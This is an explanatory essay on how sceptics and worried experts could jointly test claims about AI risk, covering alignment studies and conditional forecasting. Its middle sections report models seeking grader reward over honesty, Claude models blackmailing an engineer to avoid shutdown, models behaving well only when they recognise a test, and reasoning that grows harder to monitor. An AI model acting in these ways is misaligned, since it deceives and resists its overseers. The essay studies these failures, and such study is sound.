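*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that the institute had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer". If two camps had bet on whether it would hold, the bet would have been easy to settle. The loser could fairly have complained that nobody was defending the network and that a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, but another run could remove both objections.

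As with tests of reasoning, a success is more informative than a failure, and in these tests a model may also fail on purpose. Hacking one company is much easier than overpowering humanity, and no simulation covers everything that would take. But a sceptic who is confident because they think AI is too weak can name the abilities it lacks and check whether later models have them.

Zero Energy shows that the models can break into such a network, but AISI told them to attack and had their safeguards switched off, so the result isn't evidence that they would attack unasked.

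### Small stand-ins

To study inclination without a dangerous AI, researchers train small stand-ins called model organisms, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

An early example was an AI that played a simple video game. It earned a reward for collecting a coin, which during training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the AI still ran to the right. Nobody could have told from its training scores whether it had learned to get the coin or to run right, because both produced the same behaviour. This is the third step of the too-late argument on a tiny scale, and the test did no harm.

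Later work varies the training and tests how the resulting models behave in new situations. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) ran more than 100 training sequences and tested the resulting agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two language models on different documents about how they were meant to behave, then gave both identical training in good behaviour. The two could end up with different values, so examples of good behaviour don't by themselves determine what a model learns from them.

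A stand-in for a dangerous system can show that a failure is possible, what makes it more common, and whether a test would catch it, but not how likely it is in a far more capable system. An optimist can dismiss a bad result because the researchers built the flaw in on purpose, and a pessimist can dismiss a good one because a small model is too simple to have the flaws that matter. Stand-ins are most useful in a dispute when the two sides expect the same change in training to push the model's behaviour in opposite directions.

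### Do models learn to please the grader?

In reinforcement learning, the reward often comes from an automated grader that scores each attempt. The model might learn to do what its developers want, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which researchers call reward-seeking. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

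*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell whether a model cares about what its developers want or seeks reward. Two copies of a model are each trained on several thousand invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learns that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learns the reverse. Both copies then get the same task. A model that cares about what its developers want should do what the leadership wants in both cases, while a model that seeks reward should do what the grader rewards.

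The researchers first tested the method on stand-ins they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each stand-in had been trained to please.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model has promised a supervisor to be honest but can finish the task only by breaking the promise:

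| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. Later versions also sided more with the grader, on average, on 14 programming tests where the documents were about harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. When the documents described conflicts between users, leadership and European law, with no grader involved, the models' choices changed comparatively little during training.

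Neither camp registered a forecast, but optimists, who think training mostly teaches a model the intended task, should have predicted a small gap that stayed small. Pessimists should have predicted that the gap would grow with training. The result clearly favours the pessimists on that point. It matters for the larger dispute because a reward-seeker has no particular reason to behave well when no grader is present or when the grader has lost power over it.

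The optimist can reasonably reply that these versions of o3 had no safety training, which exists partly to prevent such behavior, and that the finding may not be general. In December 2026, vigji tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and the effect didn't appear (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). The pessimist could suspect that Olmo's training was too light to produce the effect. The two sides could check by running the test on several open models with increasing amounts of training.

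Another study offers an explanation of how such a habit spreads when nobody rewards it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait becomes more common over generations. In its simplest form, for a trait that an attempt either has or lacks,

new share = old share × (average reward with the trait / average reward overall)

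If a model thinks about its grader in 10% of its attempts, and those attempts earn an average reward of 0.6 while the others earn 0.4, the overall average is 0.42. After one round of training, the share of attempts in which it thinks about its grader is 0.10 × 0.6 / 0.42, or about 14%. After ten rounds it is 87%. Real training is messier, but in a tiny simulated model with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, traits that correlated with reward became more common even though the reward function didn't include them.

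Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a more general framework for measuring these pressures. They hope that numbers will give people common ground for testing arguments that have so far been mostly verbal. The framework predicts that with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. Working out what the grader rewards helps in every environment, including those where a more specialised trick would fail. *Physics of RL* reaches the same hypothesis with a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking take over even if it is very rare at the start.

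This is close to an ideal joint test, because the usual advice for making a model learn the right goal is to vary its training. An optimist who trusts that advice should predict that variety reduces reward-seeking, while a pessimist should predict an increase. Researchers could give several copies of a small model the same amount of training, spread over ten environments for some and a thousand for others, and then measure the gap as Højmark and colleagues did. The losing side would learn that it had been confidently wrong about how training works, and the test wouldn't require a dangerous AI.

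### Does good behaviour carry over to new situations?

In one well-known test, Claude learns that an engineer is about to shut it down, and it has the chance to blackmail the engineer. The Claude 4 models sometimes did so. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of training older Claude models not to blackmail the engineer.

Scott Alexander had already offered a pessimist's prediction in Astral Codex Ten's *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?*, where he imagines an AI's morality as a landscape with peaks at the exact situations it met in training and troughs elsewhere. He recalls that ChatGPT once refused to explain how to make methamphetamine but answered when the question was written in alternating capital and small letters. An optimist would expect a model to learn the principle behind its training examples and apply it to unfamiliar cases.

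Kutasov and colleagues first trained a model on near-copies of the test. About 10,000 examples in which the assistant resisted temptation lowered misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on near-copies didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate audits of different situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, closely fits the pattern Alexander described. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

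They also trained a model on examples less like the test, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. This worked as well as the best training on near-copies of the test, used a 28th of the data, and produced the model that did best in the separate audits. Training on stories about AIs behaving admirably, together with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although this material wasn't about blackmail. The optimist would have predicted these results.

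OpenAI also has encouraging results. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues rewarded models for beneficial behaviour in realistic situations, and the models improved on over 80% of more than 50 independent benchmarks.

Lindsey, who also works at Anthropic, gave a gloomier assessment in December, seven months after Kutasov and colleagues published. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues show that good behaviour can carry over if developers find the right data, while Lindsey describes what often happens. Still, an optimist who had read only the earlier results would probably have expected a better report from Lindsey.

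The two sides could measure how quickly the benefit fades. They would take one trained model and write new situations that differ more and more from its training data, with the pessimist writing the most different ones. Task length would be a good thing to vary, since Alexander suspects an AI could be aligned on short tasks but not on those that take a year. Each side would forecast the rate of misbehaviour on tasks lasting an hour, a day and a month.

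All of these situations would be safe in Carlsmith's terms. His plan is to study how behaviour carries over between safe situations until people understand it well enough to predict what will happen in a dangerous one. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that this prediction relies on the untested theory they object to. A theory that had correctly predicted a dozen smaller jumps would deserve more trust than one that had predicted none, but the two camps would have to argue about how much more.

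### Why clean tests count for so little

One serious failure can show that training left a model with a bad inclination, though people may disagree about what this implies for later models. Clean tests can't rule out such an inclination, however many there are. If a model behaves well in 3,000 randomly chosen situations, its failure rate in situations of that kind is probably below 0.1%. But a widely used model might face a million of them, and a 0.1% failure rate would then mean 1,000 failures. The estimate also doesn't apply to situations unlike the tests.

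Models that recognise tests make this much worse. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that says it should side with the users because graders will reward that. GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code that users preferred. The researchers taught models about the grader through documents instead of the prompt, partly because a preference stated in the prompt is easier to recognise as a trap.

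How much a set of clean tests is worth depends on how often a badly inclined model would see through them. Assume that it behaves whenever it recognises a test and misbehaves whenever it doesn't, and that a well-aligned model always behaves. Here is what 20 independent clean tests should do to someone who began 50% sure that the model was badly inclined:

| Share of tests it recognises | Chance that it passes all 20 | Confidence that it is badly inclined, after 20 passes |
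|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% | Almost 0% |
| 90% | 12% | 11% |
| 99% | 82% | 45% |

A clean test record will nearly settle the matter for an optimist who thinks models recognise half of all tests, but it will barely affect a pessimist who thinks they recognise 99%. So the recognition rate is worth testing first. Researchers have made some progress by intervening inside a model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Lindsey's team steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from the thought that it was being tested, to help find out whether it behaved well only because it had noticed the test.

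A model could recognise a test without mentioning it, and reading what a model writes is becoming a less reliable way to find out whether it has. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Stand-ins can help here as well. One team could train a model to misbehave except when it detects signs of a test. Another team, not knowing whether it has that model or an ordinary one, could then test for the misbehaviour. The share of tests that the stand-in recognised would give both sides a number to start from. The optimist would have to concede that a model can recognise that share, and the pessimist would treat it as a minimum, because a more capable model would presumably recognise more.

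## How does a conditional forecast connect a near-term event to a distant one?

A conditional forecast is the probability someone gives to one event, assuming that another event does or does not happen. People can test small stand-ins for dangerous AI this year, but they would have to wait until 2100 to learn who was right about a catastrophe this century. With conditional forecasts, they can say now how much an event in the next few years would change their minds about that risk.

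Suppose a worried expert and a sceptic disagree about X, an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. As their nearer event, C, they choose something they could observe by the end of 2030: an AI developer has to shut down an expensive system because it has been acquiring money or computing power without permission. Each of them gives a probability for X, for C, and for X under each outcome of C:

| | Worried expert | Sceptic | Gap in points |
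|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20% | 0.1% | 19.9 |
| C | 30% | 5% | |
| X if C happens | 35% | 1% | 34 |
| X if C doesn't happen | 13.6% | 0.05% | 13.5 |

The last row has to fit the others, because a person's estimates for the two outcomes must average out to their present estimate:

P(X) = P(C) × P(X|C) + P(not C) × P(X|not C)

P(X|C) is the probability of X if C happens. The expert puts P(C) at 30%, P(X|C) at 35% and P(X) at 20%. Since 0.20 = 0.30 × 0.35 + 0.70 × P(X|not C), P(X|not C) is 0.095 / 0.70, or about 13.6%.

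People who state all four numbers separately may find them inconsistent. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, gives the example of someone who starts at 10% for the distant event, thinks about a related nearer event, and finds that their two conditional forecasts average 13%. Molly considers this useful because thinking about the nearer event has clarified what the person believes.

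### Each side expects the other to move

If C happens, the expert and the sceptic both become more worried, but the gap between them grows to 34 points. If C doesn't happen, the gap shrinks to 13.5 points. The expected gap depends on whose probability for C we use. It is 0.30 × 34 + 0.70 × 13.5, or about 19.7 points, using the expert's probability, which is hardly any change from the current gap, and 14.5 points using the sceptic's.

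The averages differ because each person can expect the other's estimate to change on average, but not their own. Someone who expected new evidence to raise their estimate on average would already have a reason to raise it. The expert sees a 30% chance that their own estimate will rise by 15 points and a 70% chance that it will fall by 6.4, and these cancel out. The sceptic thinks a shutdown is unlikely, so they expect the expert's estimate to fall to 14.6% on average. The expert expects the sceptic's estimate to rise from 0.1% to about 0.34%.

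If an unlikely event would change a forecast a lot, its absence should change the forecast slightly in the opposite direction. Christiano gave an AI an 8% chance of winning gold at the Olympiad, and thought a win might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. Without a win, his probability should have fallen to about 23.7%.

The same rule limits the probability a sceptic can give to a near-term event that would alarm them. Someone who gives the distant event a 0.1% chance can't give more than a 10% chance to a near-term event that would raise their estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

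### What is a question worth?

The Forecasting Research Institute has a measure of how much someone expects to learn from a question, called the value of information. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, base it on the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. A score closer to zero is better. If the right probability is p, a forecaster who moves to it from q improves their expected score by

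d(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The value of information is its average over the two outcomes of C:

value of information = P(C) × d(P(X|C), P(X)) + P(not C) × d(P(X|not C), P(X))

With base-10 logarithms, which the institute uses, C is worth 0.0122 to the expert and 0.00036 to the sceptic, so the expert expects to learn more than 30 times as much from it. But the sceptic is already 99.9% sure that X won't happen and would expect to learn little even from knowing the outcome for certain. The institute therefore also divides each value by what the person would expect to gain from that certainty. This maximum is 0.217 for the expert and 0.0034 for the sceptic, so C scores 5.6% for the expert and 10.5% for the sceptic. The two measures rank the expert and the sceptic in opposite orders, so anyone who quotes a figure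 needs to say which measure it is.

Rosenberg and colleagues chose logarithms because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. Logarithms alone don't quite achieve this, because d is still nearly nine times larger for the change from 15% to 18%. The smaller change scores higher only after the division by the maximum.

They also combine one side's probability of C with the other side's revisions. In the example, the expert expects the sceptic to learn about five times as much from C as the sceptic expects to. Rosenberg and colleagues see such a mismatch as an opportunity to bet. Both would expect to profit from a bet on C at any odds that imply a probability between 5% and 30%.

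For joint tests, it matters more whether the answer would bring two people closer together. The institute measures this with the value of discrimination. If their estimates of X are a and b, their disagreement is d(a, b) + d(b, a), which is what each would gain by adopting the other's estimate if the other were right. Then

value of discrimination = disagreement now − [w × disagreement if C + (1 − w) × disagreement if not C]

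The weight w is a compromise between the expert's and the sceptic's probabilities for C. The expert's odds are 0.429 and the sceptic's are 0.053. The geometric mean of these odds, which is the square root of their product, is 0.150, so w is 0.150 / 1.150, or 13.1%.

By this measure they disagree by 0.477 now, 0.587 if C happens and 0.335 if it doesn't. The value of discrimination is about 0.11, so they should expect their disagreement to shrink by 23%. This would probably happen because 2030 ended without a shutdown and the expert became a little less worried, not because the sceptic became alarmed. Real questions reduce disagreement much less, and one of the best that the institute's sceptics and worried experts found would remove only about 5%.

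A negative value means that the answer is expected to increase the disagreement between two people. This can happen when good news would change only the expert's view and the sceptic thinks the news is very unlikely to come. The most likely result is then that the news doesn't come, the expert becomes more worried, and the sceptic's view stays the same.

### Asking experts for the branches

People have to come up with the questions that these formulas rank. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes hour-long interviews with three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each interviewee gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, counting a population below 5,000 as extinction. The interviewer then asked for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by a nearer date, often 2030, and would greatly raise that probability.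 The interviewee picked the best one and gave a new estimate assuming it had happened. The interviews usually went on to a later event on the same branch, and then to a third. Anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions would win $1,000.

The interviews led to 75 questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and the researchers used their answers, along with rankings by colleagues who knew the worried experts' views, to choose a shorter list. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each question that remained, and 11 worried experts answered some of them. Here are five of the questions, with their average value of information as a share of the maximum:

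| Event | Superforecasters | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world's response does little good | 6.3% | Not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems keep many people from their money, from voting, from travelling or from the internet | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI that has sought power | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| By 2070, AI investment is high, alignment still looks very hard and politicians pay too little attention | 0.5% | 10.2% |
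| By 2070, no AI is both generally capable and aligned | 0.4% | 14.7% |

The most informative questions were about concrete harm for the superforecasters and about alignment for the experts. However, a single answer can change the scores a lot. One superforecaster saw only a 0.5% chance that AI systems would keep people from their money or from voting, but would have raised their forecast of the distant event from 0.1% to 10% if that happened. That answer scored 25%, and without it the superforecasters' average would be about 0.5%. Among the superforecasters, no difference between two questions was statistically significant.

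The comparison with popular AI questions from forecasting sites is a little more reliable. Based on the same eight superforecasters' judgements, the interview questions about 2030 were on average nine times as informative as those popular questions. One popular question, whether a computer will pass the Turing test in Kurzweil and Kapor's bet, scored 0.27%.

Seven of the superforecasters also considered all 16 combinations of four events: the million deaths, the loss of access to money and voting, the power-seeking AI, and cheap pathogens that could cause extinction. Their average probability of extinction was 0.94%. It would rise to about 10% if all four events happened and fall to about 0.3% if none did. A group of events could therefore change their forecast much more than most single events could.

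### Why conditional forecasts can mislead

Only one branch ever happens, so if 2030 ends without a shutdown, nobody will be able to check the expert's 35%. The 13.6% is also hard to check, because the outcome of X may not be known until 2100, and a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was right. The forecasting site Metaculus hosts four of the conditional-trees questions, each paired with the question about extinction, in a series that ends on 1 July 2100.

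In *Improving judgments of existential risk*, Tetlock (2022) suggests also scoring forecasters on how well they predict one another's judgements, including judgements about which questions are informative. That would give them feedback within weeks, but it wouldn't reveal a mistake they all share.

Conditional forecasts also mix cause with correlation. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for the probability of catastrophe if an event happened. Participants could take this to mean what the event would cause, or what they would believe about the world after hearing of it. Most seem to have answered the second way. The paper's example is AI regulation, which might reduce the risk but might also be a sign that AI had become alarming enough for politicians to act.

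A conditional forecast can differ greatly from a causal estimate. A forecaster might think there is a 30% chance that AI will be alarming, with a 40% risk of catastrophe without regulation, and a 70% chance that it will be fairly tame, with a 5% risk. Regulation would halve the risk in both cases, but governments are likely to pass it only if AI is alarming (80%, compared with 10% if it is tame). This forecaster should put the risk at 16% if regulation passes and at 8% if it doesn't. Anyone who mistook these figures for causal estimates would conclude that regulation doubles the risk.

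The two sides may also picture different versions of C. The expert imagines a system that resisted being switched off, and the sceptic imagines a bug that made a program rent too many computers. If the bug happens, it may still count as C under the written rule, but the expert will have no good reason to move to 35%.

Even with a clear result, people may not revise their forecasts as they said they would. They will have had years of other news by then, and they can look for reasons why this particular shutdown doesn't count. There is very little evidence on how often people fail to follow through. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking whether their forecasters keep to their stated revisions when the questions begin to resolve in 2030. Two of the seven who worked through the 16 combinations gave overall estimates about four times as high as in the main survey, one rising from 0.1% to 0.4%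 and the other from 1% to 4.2%. Events in the intervening months or the exercise itself may have persuaded them.

People who have taken part in adversarial collaborations often find it hard to describe how their own beliefs changed. When Isch and colleagues asked whether anyone's beliefs had shifted, about 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated".

Finally, an indicator can become less informative once it becomes a target, which economists call Goodhart's law. Suppose governments decide to suspend any developer that reports shutting down a power-seeking AI. Developers might then report such shutdowns as maintenance. If the expert believed that half of them would go unreported, seeing no reports by 2030 would lower the expert's estimate to 17.4% instead of 13.6%.

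### Choosing an intermediate indicator

A good indicator is an event that has a real chance of happening and a real chance of not happening. McCaslin and colleagues found that interviewees tended to propose dramatic, improbable events when more ordinary and likelier ones might have been more useful. Question writers can raise the probability by lowering a threshold or by accepting several versions of an event. For example, the answer to the question about money and voting is "yes" if AI systems either freeze the assets of 1% of a country's people for over a year or stop 5% of its voters from taking part in a national election. However, a "yes" then provides less information about exactly what went wrong.

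The near-term event should also come early enough to be useful. The event that scored highest with the superforecasters involves a million deaths, which is a very late warning. The near-term event has to be distinct from the final outcome. Molly would rule out an event such as "X happens and so does something else", where X is the final outcome. Such an event is bound to look informative because it already includes that outcome.

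Both sides need to trust whoever decides whether the event has happened. Before settling on a wording, McCaslin and colleagues' question writers imagined cases where the question would resolve "yes" or "no" for the wrong reason. The expert and the sceptic could do this for each other, since the sceptic is well placed to think of harmless shutdowns and the expert is well placed to think of dangerous ones that no developer would report. Ideally, the people who measure the indicator gain nothing from the result. The pace of AI research inside companies doesn't meet this standard, because outsiders get most of the figures from the companies.

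Several indicators are harder to manipulate than one, and they depend less on the wording of any single question. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* quotes a proposal by Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock to use clusters of questions as early signs of which future is emerging. It is difficult to say what each combination of answers would mean, because four yes-or-no questions have 16 possible combinations and ten have 1,024.

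## What happened when sceptics and worried experts searched for shared tests?

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people who disagreed strongly about the risk of an AI catastrophe to spend eight weeks looking for near-term questions whose answers would change their minds. The two sides finished almost as far apart as they had started. Rosenberg and colleagues reported the results in 2024, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in 2025.

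Eleven participants, nine of them superforecasters, were sceptics who had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. The other 11 were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and the institute expected them to put the risk above 10%. The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years in which fewer than a million people are alive or the world economy is smaller than $1 trillion a year.

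The sceptics read essays that make the case for worry and questioned researchers from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Participants also argued on an online forum. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried expert spent 31.

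Over the eight weeks, the median sceptic's probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried expert's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small change came from the discussions. Six worried experts lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously that spring, after GPT-4 came out. One of the three went from 60% to 30%.

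### The search for questions about 2030

The participants and the institute came up with about 250 ideas. The institute turned the most promising into 33 questions that people spent about ten minutes each on, and four that they spent about an hour on. Here are some of the questions, with each group's median answers. For comparison, the median forecasts of catastrophe at the start were 25% among the worried experts and 0.10% among the sceptics.

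| Event by 2030 | Worried experts: chance of event | Catastrophe if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Catastrophe if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
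| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.10% |

Each group expected to learn most if people like themselves changed their minds. If alignment researchers became much less worried, the worried experts would too, but the median sceptic's forecast wouldn't change. The sceptics' other top questions were about technologies that could kill everyone and about AI seeking power, for example by swinging an election on its own initiative. The worried experts' other top questions were mostly about alignment.

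The question about METR did the most to bring the groups together. It was the most useful question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a worried expert, while the next best was the most useful for only seven. The institute measured its value on a typical pair, a sceptic under the alias Blake, who put the risk at 0.2%, and a worried expert under the alias Yael, who put it at 22.9%. If METR finds these abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's to only 0.22%, widening the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 30. If it doesn't, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4% and the gap would narrow to about 19 points.

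Blake and Yael both think the second outcome is more likely, so they should expect to disagree a little less once the question is answered. On the institute's logarithmic scale, the answer would remove 5.35% of their disagreement, which Rosenberg and colleagues convert to 1.2 of the 22.7 points. Averaging the two gaps directly gives a reduction of about 1.0 point. Some pairs' disagreement would shrink much more. One pair's would fall by 23%, mainly because the worried member's forecast would drop from 30% to 24% if METR found nothing.

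Several popular topics turned out to be useless as cruxes. The median forecast in either group wouldn't change if the American economy grew strongly, if a law required tests before AI systems were released, if AI became a partisan issue, or if AI wrote review articles and top-ten apps by itself. Many participants saw little connection between economic growth and extinction, or thought 4% growth wouldn't be very surprising because America had achieved it in the late 1990s.

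More extreme growth did matter to the worried experts, but participants disagreed about what it would mean. The median worried expert gave a 43% chance that world output would grow by 15% in some year before 2070, and the median sceptic gave 2%. Ten of the 22 participants said such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely and four saw no effect. Some thought it would show that people can control powerful AI, while others thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

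The conditional forecasts are unreliable. One question concerned a scenario in which AI caused two disasters, the second larger than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the median worried expert put the risk of an existential catastrophe in that scenario at 37%. When the group spent about an hour on nearly the same question, the median was 17%, lower than their forecast without any disasters. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

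### Why they disagreed

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement: the groups might have misunderstood each other, expected different things by 2030, expected different things after 2030, or disagreed about how to reason about the future.

Misunderstanding probably explains little of the disagreement. In a survey at the end, both groups listed the best arguments on each side, and their lists largely matched. For example, both said the sceptics' best points included how hard it would be to kill everyone and how many things would have to go wrong first. But people can summarise an argument without grasping why others find it convincing, and some participants still felt the other side had misunderstood them.

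Expectations about 2030 don't explain much of the disagreement either. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that any one of the near-term questions could account for only about 5–10% of it. They didn't ask what people would conclude if several surprising things happened together.

The groups' expectations for the longer term had more in common. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 (the medians were 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried experts). Both also saw a substantial chance that AI would eventually do terrible harm, which here means causing extinction, halving the population or making life miserable for the average person:

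| When it happens | Worried experts | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At some point in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The columns don't add up exactly because each figure is a separate median. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years, and suggests that much of the dispute is about timing. The median worried expert expected that in 2045 AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Sceptics thought that robots would lag behind, that some important tasks would still need people, and that society might decide against using powerful AI widely.

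Nobody can check a forecast for the year 3023, so this agreement doesn't provide a joint test, but it may still matter for policy. One sceptic wrote that governments should respond to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity as they would to a 25% chance, because both are far too high.

The groups also reasoned differently. Sceptics tended to multiply the probabilities of everything that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while worried experts multiplied the probabilities of everything that would have to go right for it to survive. If extinction takes six failures, each with a 30% chance given the ones before it, its probability is 0.3⁶, or about 0.07%. If survival takes six successes, each with an 80% chance given the ones before it, its probability is 0.8⁶, or about 26%, which leaves a 74% chance of disaster. The result depends largely on which outcome is assumed to require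 the long list of conditions.

Each side cited a precedent for its assumption. Sceptics pointed out that the world usually changes slowly and that detailed theories about the future usually fail. Worried experts pointed out that large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived, and asked why people should expect to do better alongside something more intelligent than themselves. Worried experts were also more willing to trust an argument with many theoretical steps, whereas sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour first.

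Researchers could test this last difference without waiting for dangerous AI. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest checking whether people who trust long theoretical arguments are better or worse at forecasting other subjects.

### Would other people or other questions have done better?

The choice of participants limits what the study can show about why people disagree. Most of the sceptics were professional-grade forecasters and the worried group consisted of specialists, so the sceptics' distrust of theory may have come from their forecasting experience rather than their views about AI. Sceptical AI researchers such as Yann LeCun might have chosen different cruxes. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study and was concerned about AI risk, recommended some of the worried experts. With only 11 people on each side, chance could explain much of the ranking of the questions.

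The study's definition of existential catastrophe may also have made the groups look further apart than they were. It excluded an AI takeover that kept a few million people alive in a working economy. One worried expert lowered a forecast after deciding that such a takeover was more likely, relative to extinction, than they had previously thought. A broader definition reduces the disagreement but doesn't remove it. When the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median worried expert gave a 32% chance and the median sceptic 1%.

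Even the best question was loosely worded. An AI might count as "avoiding being shut down" if it rented servers from several companies, so that other copies survived when one switched it off. Or it might have to break into secure private computing centres and hide there, which is much harder, especially for a large model that needs specialised chips. The two sides may have been forecasting different events.

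*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes the mathematician Robert Aumann's theorem that perfectly rational people who start from the same beliefs can't go on disagreeing once their current probabilities, and their rationality, are common knowledge among them. The theorem may seem to suggest that people who spend weeks on a disagreement and barely change their minds must be biased. If the two groups had given each other's opinions equal weight, averaging their odds as the institute does, both would have ended at about 1.8%.

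But the theorem requires both groups to start from the same beliefs, and they plainly didn't. Each group also doubted the other's reasoning, which gave it reason to discount the other's opinion. And they had seen little new evidence about AI itself. Adversarial collaborations in psychology usually run an experiment. After one such experiment, a scientist told Isch and colleagues that it had shown "when my collaborator’s intuition holds and when mine" does. This project instead produced questions whose answers were still seven years away.

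So the failure to converge is weak evidence of bias. Another troubling sign was that worried experts often said particular new policies would hardly affect their forecasts, yet several lowered their forecasts during the project because policymakers had started paying attention.

### Does accuracy about 2025 earn trust about 2100?

If neither group can persuade the other, one could compare their track records. The sceptics came from the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts competed to make accurate forecasts and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Here too, neither group persuaded the other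 much.

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had badly underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. These are the average probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
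|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' gives a likelihood ratio of between 2 and 4 on each of the four questions. Multiplied together, the ratios come to about 65 in the experts' favour, but the real figure is much lower because the questions aren't independent. Anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI progress would have been wrong on all four. The results still count against the superforecasters' judgement of how fast AI was improving.

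This is weaker evidence about their judgement of risk. Across all 38 questions, which also covered weapons and climate technology, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both had been too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The institute also compared each person's accuracy on these near-term questions with their forecasts of long-term risks, and the correlations were all close to zero.

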